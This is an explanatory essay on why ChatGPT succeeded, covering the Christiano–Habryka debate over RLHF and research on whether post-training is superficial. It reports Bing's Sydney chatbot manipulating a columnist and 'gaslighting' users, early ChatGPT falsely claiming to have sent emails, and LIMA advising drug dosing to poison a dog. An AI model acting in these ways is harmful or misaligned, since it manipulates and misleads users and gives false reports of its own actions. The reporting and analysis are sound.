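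Outsiders could chat with the model, and many did. Altman (2025), in *Reflections*, writes that OpenAI built ChatGPT after noticing how much developers enjoyed talking to the model in the Playground. But a company that wanted to offer the same experience to everybody risked being refused under the review process, and would have had only a few weeks to act after that process was relaxed. It is therefore unfair to say that outsiders had overlooked an obvious product.

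In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, from 2025, Altman recalled that copywriting was the only thing API customers had managed to build a real business on with GPT-3. The model may not have been good enough for much else. OpenAI's rules may also have played a part, since OpenAI permitted copywriting and had simplified its rules for it in January 2022.

### Why OpenAI expected so little

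OpenAI's employees were comparing ChatGPT with a better model that the public had never seen. Altman told Stratechery that the company finished training GPT-4 in about August 2022 and at first planned to use it for the chatbot. Once the staff were used to GPT-4, they no longer thought GPT-3.5 was very good, and many feared that a chatbot based on it would impress nobody. Altman wanted to release the chat interface first because he thought seeing it and GPT-4 at the same time would be too much of a shock. According to Business Insider, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later wrote that the team had expected the real excitement to come with GPT-4.

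Early testers' reactions gave little reason to expect ChatGPT to succeed. Schulman told Manke that 30 or 40 friends and family members had tried it and basically liked it, but "no one really raved about it". The Verge reported about 50 testers, and Fedus recalled that about a tenth of them, which would be five people, used it every day. Two of those five were company founders who kept it open for 12 to 16 hours a day. Brockman told Kahn that the testers weren't sure what to talk to it about.

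OpenAI nearly abandoned the chatbot. Simon Willison (2025) quotes a *Forbes* report that the company shelved it in the autumn of 2022 to work on assistants for particular fields, and returned to it in November after those assistants failed to catch on inside the company. Kahn adds that OpenAI lacked the right data to train them. Meta had also set a discouraging example that month by withdrawing its science chatbot, Galactica, after it produced false research. Mark Chen, now OpenAI's chief research officer, recalled on the OpenAI podcast that the night before the launch, the team was still deciding whether to go ahead.

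Some of these memories conflict. In March 2023, Fedus told Heaven that the private test had given the team confidence that people might really enjoy ChatGPT, and Schulman said that the testers' impressions had been positive. Altman said in January 2023 that he would have expected about a tenth of the attention, but in 2025 he told Stratechery that he had thought ChatGPT would do well. The earlier statements are probably more reliable, because two years of success could have coloured later memories.

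ChatGPT probably grew partly because its users learned from each other. Schulman told Manke that people showed each other how to use it and got ideas from what others had done. In the days after the launch, his Twitter feed was full of screenshots of conversations, and in December a member of the public who didn't know what to ask had thousands of examples. A test with 50 people could not have revealed this effect, because testers had few other users to learn from.

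The low expectations are good evidence that OpenAI had not noticed a large improvement in ability from its existing GPT-3.5 models to ChatGPT. They are weaker evidence that there was no improvement, because employees who used GPT-4 every day could easily have missed a modest one.

### Ability, usability, cost and permission

Before ChatGPT, four barriers could have kept people from getting something useful out of a language model: the model might lack the ability, it might take too much skill to use, it might cost too much, or OpenAI might not allow the use. OpenAI had different rules for individuals who wanted to chat with a model and companies that wanted to offer a chatbot to the public.

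| Barrier | 29 November 2022 | 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | text-davinci-003, released the day before | Another GPT-3.5 model, tuned for conversation and possibly a little more factual |
| Usability | A text box with settings, in which the user maintains the conversation | A chat page that maintains the conversation |
| Cost to the user | $18 of credit, then $0.02 per 1,000 tokens | Free |
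| Permission for individuals | An account, in supported countries | An account |
| Permission for companies | No approval needed since October, after years of restrictions on chatbots | No change, but OpenAI now offered a chatbot itself |

The release removed most of the difficulty of using the model and made it free to users. It hardly changed what an individual was allowed to do. The restrictions on companies didn't stand in the way, because OpenAI didn't need anyone's permission to offer a chatbot. Ability changed less than ease of use and price did, at least compared with text-davinci-003. Someone who had last tried the GPT-3 of 2020 would have noticed a much larger change in ability.

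The launch week is the closest thing to an experiment on these barriers. Text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT were closely related models released two days apart. Text-davinci-003 got some attention in the technology press, while ChatGPT got a million users in five days. The comparison is imperfect because the API model had been out for only two days when ChatGPT launched, and the two also differed in conversational training. But a difference in ability is unlikely to explain most of the difference in response.

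In lecture slides from May 2023, *Chain of thought prompting, Instruction tuning*, computer scientist Ludwig Schmidt describes text-davinci-002 as having basically the same functionality as ChatGPT and concludes, "User interface is key!" (Schmidt, 2023). He gives no measurement for this comparison, and text-davinci-002 did worse than later models on some tests without worked examples.

An attractive interface was not enough without access. OpenAI had demonstrated a chatbot at Microsoft's Build conference earlier in 2022 and, according to The Verge, hardly anyone noticed. The audience may have been unimpressed by that version, but they were also watching someone else use it, and much of ChatGPT's appeal came from people asking it their own questions.

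The product reading and the overhang reading overlap on usability. Schulman told Heaven that ChatGPT more readily infers what a user wants, and that users can get what they want "by going back and forth". Each follow-up message is a form of elicitation. Someone who would never have written a prompt with three worked examples could get a better answer from the same weights by pointing out a mistake, asking for more detail or requesting another version. Standard benchmarks mostly score only the first reply to each question, so two models can have nearly the same score even if one is much easier to steer towards a good answer.

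## The dispute over whether human feedback or public reach made ChatGPT succeed

In January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published an essay defending his work on RLHF. He worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, hoping that training models on people's judgements would be a first step towards controlling much more capable systems. Some others who worried about controlling such systems thought the work had backfired by making AI more profitable and so speeding up its development. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many safety researchers publish, argued this in the comments. If RLHF had made ChatGPT succeed, then people trying to make AI safer had helped start a race to develop AI.

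### What each side credited

Habryka wrote that RLHF was "approximately the only difference" between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He doubted that anyone else would soon have done the same because, he said, a year and a half had passed since GPT-3 and the only other company with a working RLHF system was Anthropic, many of whose staff had come from OpenAI. ChatGPT actually came out two and a half years after GPT-3. The longer gap makes it more striking that nobody else had done it, but it also gave the base model more time to improve.

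Christiano replied that text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned with RLHF, was only a modest improvement on text-davinci-002, which it had tuned with supervised learning. He thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to the public and had made it easy to reach. People hadn't noticed the progress since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was, and they found out all at once. The base model had also improved, and in his view earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their models were far weaker. He expected that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

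Habryka's claim about GPT-3 is wrong as he stated it, because GPT-3.5 had a new base model that could do things the old one couldn't. Whether the effect of RLHF was "modest" depends on the test. Ye and colleagues found the two models about equal on two language tests when the prompt contained examples, but text-davinci-003 was clearly ahead when the prompt had no examples, which is how most people ask questions.

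Habryka's better argument was that the biggest problem with earlier chatbots had been stopping them from saying controversial things, and that supervised examples would have given OpenAI much less control over this than human feedback did. One participant guessed that the two methods differ little in producing good replies but more in preventing bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely on how well it avoids bad replies. Gwern added that average scores on a fixed test show little about how a model responds to users who are trying to make it misbehave.

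People who had used the models disagreed too. Ajeya Cotra, another safety researcher, thought the free, convenient interface explained most of the excitement, and that a journalist or investor would have been about as impressed by a model tuned with cruder methods. Matthew Barnett had run several small Turing tests on text-davinci-002 with poor results, and found ChatGPT much better at dialogue the day it came out. None of them reported a blind comparison.

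In 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked John Schulman, who had led the ChatGPT team, whether anybody could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public tuning service. Schulman said that someone with access to GPT-3.5 could have made something "decently close", but not by training once on replies that people had written, because a model has trouble fitting text it might not have been able to produce itself. He said it would have taken several rounds in which people edited the model's own outputs, a process he compared to reinforcement learning.

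Schulman's answer falls between the two positions, and much depends on what counts as reinforcement learning. OpenAI had tuned text-davinci-002 on model outputs that people had rated highly. Some participants counted that as a kind of reinforcement learning and others as imitation. One participant explained that a model that imitates a pool of acceptable replies ends up about as good as the typical reply in the pool, while reinforcement learning keeps pushing the model towards the best-rated ones. On either definition, people's ratings shaped the model, so Christiano's alternative to RLHF could still have relied heavily on human feedback.

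Some of the training needed little data. Early versions of ChatGPT would output false statements that they had sent an email or called a taxi. Schulman recalled that about 30 examples were enough to train the model to respond that it couldn't do such things, including things the examples didn't mention. He also told Patel that the chat format had improved the human feedback. Labelers had found it confusing to judge whether a model had completed a text "in a nice or helpful way", but they had an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should behave. Choosing a product that suited the public also made the model easier to train, so it is hard to separate the contributions of human feedback and public reach to ChatGPT's success.

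### Ten billion dollars and a few weeks

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had sped up AI as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. Christiano at first found this unreasonable, so Habryka explained the figure. He put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including large companies' internal spending, and guessed that it could vary by about half. Half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, might depend on which products took off. The $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of that, which seemed plausible for the most successful AI product so far.

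Another participant thought the totals were much too high. If a company invests $50 billion in a year, pays an average salary of $300,000 and spends two dollars on equipment for every dollar of pay, it has to employ about 55,000 people on AI. The participant guessed that the total for all the major companies was about $50 billion, and $10 billion would be a fifth of that.

Christiano also suspected double counting. If ChatGPT, GPT-3, Google's decisions and Microsoft's willingness to invest are each credited with a huge effect, the total soon exceeds the amount by which investment could plausibly have varied. He later partly withdrew this objection, because when causes are independent, the squares of their effects add up rather than the effects themselves. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, since 100 × 10²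 = 100².

Once he understood how broadly Habryka was counting, Christiano accepted the $10 billion figure, which was 2% to 5% of the total. He thought an increase of that size might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. He estimated that the release as a whole brought it forward by one to four weeks.

Habryka's estimate was eight to sixteen weeks. By this point he and Christiano agreed on how much money ChatGPT attracted but disagreed about what effect the money would have. Habryka thought it would go more directly into building advanced AI, so each dollar would count for three to five times as much as an average one. Applying that to Christiano's one or two weeks gives three to ten weeks. Habryka also allowed for the extra money drawing in more, and for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race far more intense.

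Habryka gave RLHF at least half the credit for ChatGPT's impact. Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was doing it, bringing powerful AI forward by a few days.

### Whether GPT-4 would have closed the gap

Christiano's other objection was that the public's view of language models was so far behind what they could do that something would soon have corrected it even without ChatGPT, "probably at the GPT-4 release" if not before. He therefore thought it made more sense to estimate how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long, than to treat the $10 billion as money nobody would otherwise have spent.

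OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have come out that day and attracted the same money even without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT brought $10 billion of investment forward by fifteen weeks. In that case, it must have brought advanced AI forward by much less, because most investment was unaffected. Habryka's estimate of eight to sixteen weeks is believable only if GPT-4 alone would not have caused the same reaction, or if the earlier start permanently changed the AI race.

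A better model alone might not have closed the gap. OpenAI said the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could be subtle in casual conversation and showed up on more complex tasks (Fortune, 2023). Casual users would have found GPT-4 much the same as ChatGPT, and if OpenAI had sold it only to developers, the public might have ignored it as they had ignored text-davinci-003. The gap would probably have closed when some company offered a good model on a chat page that anyone could use.

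That was likely to happen soon. Microsoft was already working on a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, and *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that some employees there had feared ChatGPT would draw attention away from it. Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* links to a forum post in which a user in India described talking to a preview of the Bing chatbot on 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out. Christiano was probably right that the public would have caught up within months. It is less certain that the race would have been the same, because Google might have responded differently to a chatbot inside a search engine it had long beaten.

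Fortune also reported that OpenAI had made a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in January 2023. The amount matches Habryka's estimate but doesn't confirm it, because Habryka meant investment across the whole industry and because Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had already seen an early version of the newer model in the summer of 2022.

### Closing an overhang early

Christiano also argued in his essay that holding RLHF back, as some people thought researchers should have done, would at best have created an overhang. People would have underestimated AI for longer, so progress would have been slower for a while, then faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. He applied the same reasoning to spending. If the first system able to transform the world costs $10 billion to train, developers have less room to scale up suddenly than if it costs $1 billion.

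Revealing AI ability every year means smaller jumps for the public, but it may also attract investment that leaves less time before AI reaches a given level. Suppose, as an invented example, that ability rises by 10 points a year. The public adjusts to 10 points at a time if developers reveal it every year, but faces a jump of 30 if they hide it for three years. Now suppose that revealing it attracts investors, and ability rises by 12 points a year as a result. The public never faces a jump of more than 12 points, but after three years ability has risen by 36 points instead of 30.

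Christiano preferred the smaller shock because he thought most useful safety work would happen late, when researchers had models capable enough to deceive people or exploit flaws in their training. He therefore valued extra time with weak models less. Schulman similarly told Patel that he would rather companies keep releasing slightly better systems than lock them down and cause a "big buildup in potential energy".

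Habryka objected that early disclosure reaches investors as well as safety researchers. He worried less about the weeks lost than about the number of companies that would join in. He considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the existing AI laboratories, and expected regulation to be much harder once both had committed themselves. Another participant thought regulation could become easier, because large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller competitors, and a public alarmed by sudden change might demand it.

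Christiano's own views limit his argument. He claimed that the overhang would cancel most of the benefit of delay, so delay would still have gained some time. He also believed that supervised training works nearly as well as RLHF. If so, holding back RLHF would have hidden very little. The overhang argument applies better to the decision to release a chatbot to the public, since Christiano credited that release with correcting people's expectations.

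### Bing Chat as a test

Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot, known internally as Sydney, in February 2023. It ran on a stronger base model than ChatGPT but behaved much worse. According to Fortune (2023), it told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and tried to convince him to leave his wife. Habryka returned to the discussion with Bing as new evidence. Gwern had guessed that Microsoft had tuned the model on sample dialogues without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, Bing showed what a company gets from the next best method after RLHF, and the result was "economically unviable".

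Gwern had several reasons for guessing that Sydney lacked RLHF. Sydney tended to repeat itself, as base models do. Microsoft had less than three months to prepare after ChatGPT's release, and RLHF is difficult to set up. A Microsoft manager had also described the safety work at length without mentioning reinforcement learning. In March, Microsoft confirmed Gwern's other guess, that the model was a form of GPT-4, but it did not confirm that the February version lacked RLHF.

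Later reporting didn't settle why Bing Chat misbehaved. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft not to rush the model into Bing without further training, but this doesn't establish what kind of training was missing. *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* raised the possibility that such behaviour is harder to remove from larger models. An essay in Communications of the ACM suggested that Microsoft had tried unsuccessfully to reuse an existing RLHF model with a newer base model.

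Schulman's account makes these theories more plausible. He told Patel that OpenAI first tuned GPT-4 with the methods it used for its instruction-following models, which he called its flagship reinforcement learning effort. He said the results were very good but sometimes "pretty unhinged", so GPT-4 could evidently misbehave even after OpenAI's own post-training.

The two chatbots also differed in several other ways.

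| | ChatGPT | Bing Chat, February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | GPT-3.5 | An early version of GPT-4 |
| Tuning | Example conversations, then RLHF | Unpublished, possibly supervised only |
| Intended personality | Helpful assistant | Polite but slightly edgy |
| Live web search | No | Yes |

Sydney's personality was partly deliberate. Mikhail Parakhin, who had run Bing, told the podcast Latent Space in 2026 that his team had put a lot of effort into shaping it, because a slightly edgy character draws people in. He also said that Microsoft had first released Sydney in India, on a model it had built with the chipmaker Nvidia, and that users there had complained of the chatbot "gaslighting" them. If he remembers correctly, some of the bad behaviour began before Microsoft was using an OpenAI model. But in February 2023 he had written that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with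 no complaints of this type.

Parakhin gave another explanation at the time, which was that in long conversations the model lost track of who had said what and began predicting the user's next message instead of replying, so arguments tended to continue. Microsoft responded by limiting conversation length. Web search may have made the problem worse, because the chatbot could find articles about its strange behaviour and carry on in the same style.

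The claim that Bing's chatbot was unviable is also doubtful. The writer of Stratechery called an exchange with the chatbot, known as Sydney, the most "mind-blowing computer experience" of his life. As TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* noted, it never became as popular as ChatGPT. But it came later, had a waiting list and was part of a search engine that most people didn't use.

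Bing is good evidence that a stronger base model and a large audience don't guarantee a well-behaved product, which supports Habryka's general view that tuning matters, but it is weak evidence that the tuning has to be RLHF. Someone replied to Habryka that Microsoft had probably just done the supervised training badly, since text-davinci-002 and Google's early 2022 chatbot LaMDA didn't repeat themselves as Sydney did, even though neither had been through RLHF. Habryka offered to bet that Bing would still fail far worse than ChatGPT if Microsoft tried to fix it with more supervised training alone. By 1 March, Parakhin was describing an update that included models tuned with RLHF, so the conditions for the bet were never met.

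## Assistants made from base models with little or no extra training

Christiano had expected supervised training on good dialogues to work about as well as RLHF. Two experiments in 2023 tested how well a base model could work as an assistant with little or no extra training. One trained the model on 1,000 examples without reinforcement learning, and the other used only a prompt.

### A thousand examples

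In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's base model LLaMA on 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses. They took 400 from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from a public collection of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves. They made the prompts as varied as they could but wanted every response to read as if the same helpful assistant had written it.

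Crowd workers then compared the tuned model, also called LIMA, with other models on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's response equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's chatbot Bard and 65% against text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. They therefore preferred GPT-4's response 57% of the time. LIMA and text-davinci-003 had different base models, so the result between them doesn't prove that 1,000 examples beat RLHF. LIMA also did better than the same LLaMA model tuned on 52,000 machine-written examples, which is a fairer comparison.

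Training a smaller LLaMA model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples didn't change the quality of its responses, as graded by ChatGPT. Filtering the examples for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale.

None of LIMA's 1,000 training examples had more than one exchange. The model could still hold a conversation, but it failed in 15 of 42 turns. The researchers added 30 conversations and tuned the base model again, and the new version failed in 1 of 46. The share of excellent responses rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty conversations probably could not have taught a model to follow a discussion unless it had largely learned to do so already. Schulman remembered a similar number of examples being enough to stop ChatGPT from falsely reporting that it had sent an email.

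Zhou and colleagues proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". Under this hypothesis, alignment (the post-training that turns a model into an assistant) teaches the model which formats to use with people. If that is right, a fairly small set of examples should be enough for this training.

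LIMA was less dependable than a commercial product. Its training data included 13 examples of how to handle dangerous or offensive requests. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, including only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When a user planned to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA recommended a drug and explained the dosing. This fits Habryka's view that supervised examples give a company less control over bad responses than human feedback does, though 13 examples are too few to be a serious test of supervised safety training.

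### A prompt in place of training

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) used a method they called URIAL, which put the same 671 words before every request and left the model's weights unchanged. The text described a helpful and honest assistant, then gave three example requests with answers. The answers were in the style of ChatGPT, with a friendly opening, numbered points where these suited the question, and a short summary at the end.

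GPT-4 graded the responses to 800 ordinary requests, and ChatGPT graded the responses to 200 harmful ones. The table gives average grades, on a scale from 1 to 5, across six qualities, including helpfulness, factuality and safety. The plain prompt contained the request in a simple template. The tuned versions are the ones the developers, Meta and Mistral, released.

| Base model | Plain prompt | URIAL prompt | Tuned version |
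|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | Not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

On the smaller Llama model, the prompt produced about nine-tenths of the improvement that tuning did. The other two models did better with the prompt than with tuning, and the largest scored within 0.01 of gpt-3.5-turbo. Tuning also made some answers worse. For example, the tuned Mistral model answered no when asked whether Facebook had changed its name, while the base model with the prompt gave the new name.

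Much of the improvement came from style, since a prompt with plainly written examples raised the 7B Llama model's grade only to 3.18. Lin and colleagues thought that mathematics, coding and tool use might still need tuning.

They also looked for the places where tuning changes what a model writes. They had the tuned version of Llama 2 7B write a response, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and the response so far, then checked how highly it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen. Over 1,000 requests, that token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its first three choices 92.2% of the time. The exceptions were mostly words such as "However", "Here" and "Thank", or parts of refusals and warnings, and they were most common near the start of a response. The two models usually agreed on words that carried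 facts.

Lin and colleagues considered this direct evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis. But their test helps the base model a lot, because at every position it is continuing text that the tuned model wrote. If the base model wrote on its own, with a 77.7% chance of choosing the same token as the tuned model at each position, it would match ten tokens in a row only about 8% of the time. Many of the differences would be harmless, but others would make the response worse, and the base model would then have to continue from its own worse text.

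### Imitating ChatGPT

Both experiments relied mainly on opinions about which responses were good. A forum post, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, criticized the LIMA results for including no benchmark tests. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tuned open models on ChatGPT's responses and found that leaving out such tests matters.

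The imitation models had between 1.5 billion and 13 billion parameters. They were trained on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's responses as good as or better than ChatGPT's. Yet on exam questions, programming problems and factual questions, the imitation models did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. On Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA's score fell from 20 to 15 after imitation training, while ChatGPT scored 31.

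The models had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT's response contained a list, the imitation model's did too 81% of the time, compared with 13% for untuned LLaMA and 83% for a second response from ChatGPT. In one example, an imitation model compared two machine-learning methods with ChatGPT's layout and confident tone, but got the comparison completely wrong. Raters who don't know the subject can easily miss such errors.

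These results weaken LIMA's and URIAL's evidence, since a rater who likes ChatGPT's style will reward any model that has it. But they don't weaken the hypothesis itself. Gudibande and colleagues agreed that pretraining is the main source of a model's ability, and found that using a larger base model helped far more than adding imitation data. If training on many ChatGPT responses couldn't bring LLaMA up to ChatGPT's level, the difference between them probably lay mostly in their base models.

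Narrow imitation worked better. Tuning the same LLaMA model on 6,000 short factual questions and answers, generated by ChatGPT in the style of Natural Questions, raised its score from 20 to 27. The questions covered only a tiny part of Wikipedia, so most of the gain probably came from facts LLaMA had already learned but had not been producing in the expected form.

### More examples, better reasoning

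A firmer test of the superficial alignment hypothesis is whether a few examples are enough. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing numbers of examples, up to 10,000, and scored them on standard tests. Scores kept rising, roughly in proportion to D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples and b is a constant that depends on the model and task. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by 10^(1/5), or about 1.6.

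They also tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 worked maths problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test and the maths version 46.5%. GPT-4o then compared their responses to the same problems, using the instructions from the LIMA study. It preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the maths version 0.24% of the time, even though the maths version was right three times as often.

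The models had largely learned the required format after the first 100 examples and improved little at it after that. Their reasoning errors kept falling as the training data grew to the full set.

A few examples are often not enough. But the extra examples may not have taught the models new ways to reason, because a model may be able to do something and still need a lot of training to do it reliably. Larger models gained more from the same examples, which suggests that the training built on what they had learned in pretraining.

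In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Nathan Lambert says he thinks post-training mostly extracts and amplifies useful behaviour already in the base model. He rejects the word "superficial", though, because how much comes out depends heavily on the data. He and his colleagues raised the average score of an open model, OLMoE, from 35 to 48 by improving its post-training while leaving most of its pretraining unchanged. He also sees support for elicitation in the curves for large training sets, since most of the gain comes early.

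Post-training can add knowledge to a model and make it better at using that knowledge. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote questions about 100 events from after the end of Llama 3 8B's training data, and the model answered 8% of them correctly. After tuning on the questions and answers, it answered 65% correctly. It got only 37% on questions that took one more step, such as naming the father of the singer with the most-streamed song of 2023. A version first tuned on older multi-step questions got 55% on these. The results refute the claim that post-training teaches nothing new, but not the weaker claim by Zhou and colleagues that a model's knowledge and abilities are learned "almost entirely" during pretraining.

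### Changing only the last layer

How much of post-training is superficial depends on how "superficial" is defined. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, defined it by where in the network the change takes place. Most of a transformer's layers turn the text so far into a long list of numbers, and a final layer turns that list into a score for each possible next token. The researchers trained only the final layer of a Llama 2 base model to match the token probabilities of the chat version. The resulting model can favour different words, but it processes the text just as the base model does. They counted whatever this recovered of the chat version's behaviour as superficial.

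| Test (percent) | Model | Base | New final layer | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems solved | 7B | 3.7 | 14.0 | 23.0 |
| Maths problems solved | 13B | 6.6 | 22.6 | 32.4 |
| True and informative answers | 7B | 34 | 66 | 68 |
| True and informative answers | 13B | 23 | 55 | 71 |
| Harmful responses | 7B | 66 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful responses | 13B | 80 | 0 | 0 |

The new final layer did as well as full post-training on safety. It recovered an average of 58% of the gain in maths and 78% of the gain in truthfulness, so part of the improvement in both needed changes deeper in the network.

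One of the maths problems asked for the total price of three kinds of pastry, sold by the dozen. The base model added the prices of one dozen of each and answered $203. With the new final layer, it correctly calculated the three amounts as $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894. The chat model gave the right sum, $694. Even when given the chat model's correct working, the base model predicted 8 as the most likely opening digit of the sum. In a token-by-token count like Lin and colleagues', this is one disagreement among dozens of tokens, although it determines whether the answer is right.

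Another of their experiments is good evidence of latent ability. They trained a simple correction to the 7B base model's token scores, then applied it to the 13B base model. The larger model's maths score rose from 6.6% to 16.8%, while the 7B model reached only 11.1% with the same correction. The correction contained nothing learned from a 13B model, so the larger model's advantage must have come from its own pretraining.

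*What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reviews this research and takes a similar view, that much of the gap between base and tuned models is stylistic but reasoning may be an exception. The final layer is a rather arbitrary boundary between superficial and deeper changes, though. In Llama 2 7B it has about 131 million weights, which is a lot for a superficial change, and a short prompt can affect every layer's processing without changing any weights.

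### Counting the bits that have to be added

Researchers had measured how superficial alignment is by counting training examples, changed weights or words of prompt, but these counts can't be compared directly. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) proposed a common unit, the amount of information someone has to add to a model for it to reach a chosen score.

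Let T be a task, such as solving school maths problems, δ the score to be reached and θ the model's weights. A program P can run the model, put text in front of a question or train the model further before using it. The complexity of the task given the model is

C(T, δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }

Here len(P) is the program's length in bits, and score(P, θ) is its average score on problems drawn from the task. The complexity C(T, δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target score with the model's help, and C(T, δ) is the length of the shortest program that reaches it without the model. For school maths, the program without the model is presumably enormous, because it would have to include everything needed to understand English and plan a solution. The difference, C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ), is the information that the model contains about the task at that score.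 The superficial alignment hypothesis is then the claim that, for many hard tasks, C(T, δ | θ) is small even when δ is high.

Suppose a base model solves 20% of a set of maths problems when asked plainly. A 500-byte program that adds two worked examples to each question raises the score to 60%. At 8 bits per byte, the complexity at 60% is therefore at most 4,000 bits. A second program contains 100 kilobytes of solved problems and trains the model on them. It scores 70%, so the complexity at 70% is at most 800,000 bits. A third contains 5 megabytes of adjustments to the weights and scores 72%, so the complexity at 72% is at most 40 million bits. If somebody later finds a 300-byte prompt that also scores 70%, the upper bound at 70% drops to 2,400 bits, even though the model is the same.

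Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried these three kinds of program. They counted the script and everything it carried towards the program's length, but did not count the Python language or its public libraries. They also let the program use the model to compress its text. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10. Text to which the model gives high probability adds very little to the length, so the measure mostly counts what is new to the model.

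### From half a kilobyte to several gigabytes

The researchers measured three open base models, SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B. Without help, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K math problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%, and one of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. Much longer programs did hardly any better. In English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

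Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, compressed training data among the medium ones and weight adjustments among the longest. LIMA and URIAL had therefore tested different parts of the same curve. The curve also explains how Zhou and Raghavendra could both be right, because a modest score can require few bits while each further improvement requires more.

Some models needed much larger programs to gain the last few points. Olmo 3 7B needed about 625 kilobytes to reach its best GSM8K score, 67.6%, and about 3 megabytes to reach its best score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. SmolLM3 needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes before its GSM8K score levelled off at 58.4%.

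That last figure is probably much too high. Three billion weights at two bytes each take up about 6 gigabytes, so the program almost certainly contained a complete retuned copy of the model. But the GSM8K training data compresses to about 4 megabytes. A program that contained this data and repeated the training exactly would produce the same weights and be less than a thousandth as long. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that all their figures are upper limits, and no method can compute the true minimum. No one can yet estimate C(T, δ) either, so the total information a model has about a task remains unknown.

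Post-training made the programs much shorter. For the post-trained versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B, adding bits beyond about 10,000 (1.25 kilobytes) made almost no difference to the score. For Olmo 3 7B, that is about 500 times shorter than for the base model on GSM8K and 2,500 times shorter on IFEval. Both models' best scores also rose, with SmolLM3's going from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval.

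The comparison can't show that post-training only brought out abilities the base models already had, because both models' post-training included training data for these two tests. The developers had therefore put into the weights some of what a program would otherwise have had to supply. SmolLM3's post-training also used a large amount of text, about 150 gigabytes, after an intermediate stage that used 12.8 terabytes.

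### Latency as a matter of degree

By this measure, latency is a matter of degree and depends on the target score, because each score takes a different number of bits to reach. For Olmo 3 32B, 72% on GSM8K is highly latent and 78% is somewhat less so, while 95% might take more information than anyone has tried adding.

Earlier results fit on the same scale. "Let's think step by step", which greatly improved text-davinci-002's arithmetic, is 24 characters, or under 200 bits even without compression. URIAL's prompt is about 1,000 tokens, and LIMA's training data is about 750,000. Recent news is at the far end of the scale because the program has to contain the facts.

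Nobody outside OpenAI can make the measurement for GPT-3.5 because the company hasn't released its weights. But the idea gives a rough sense of how large the gap was between developers and the public before ChatGPT. Someone typing a question gives the model perhaps a sentence of guidance, while a developer could give it a page of carefully chosen examples.

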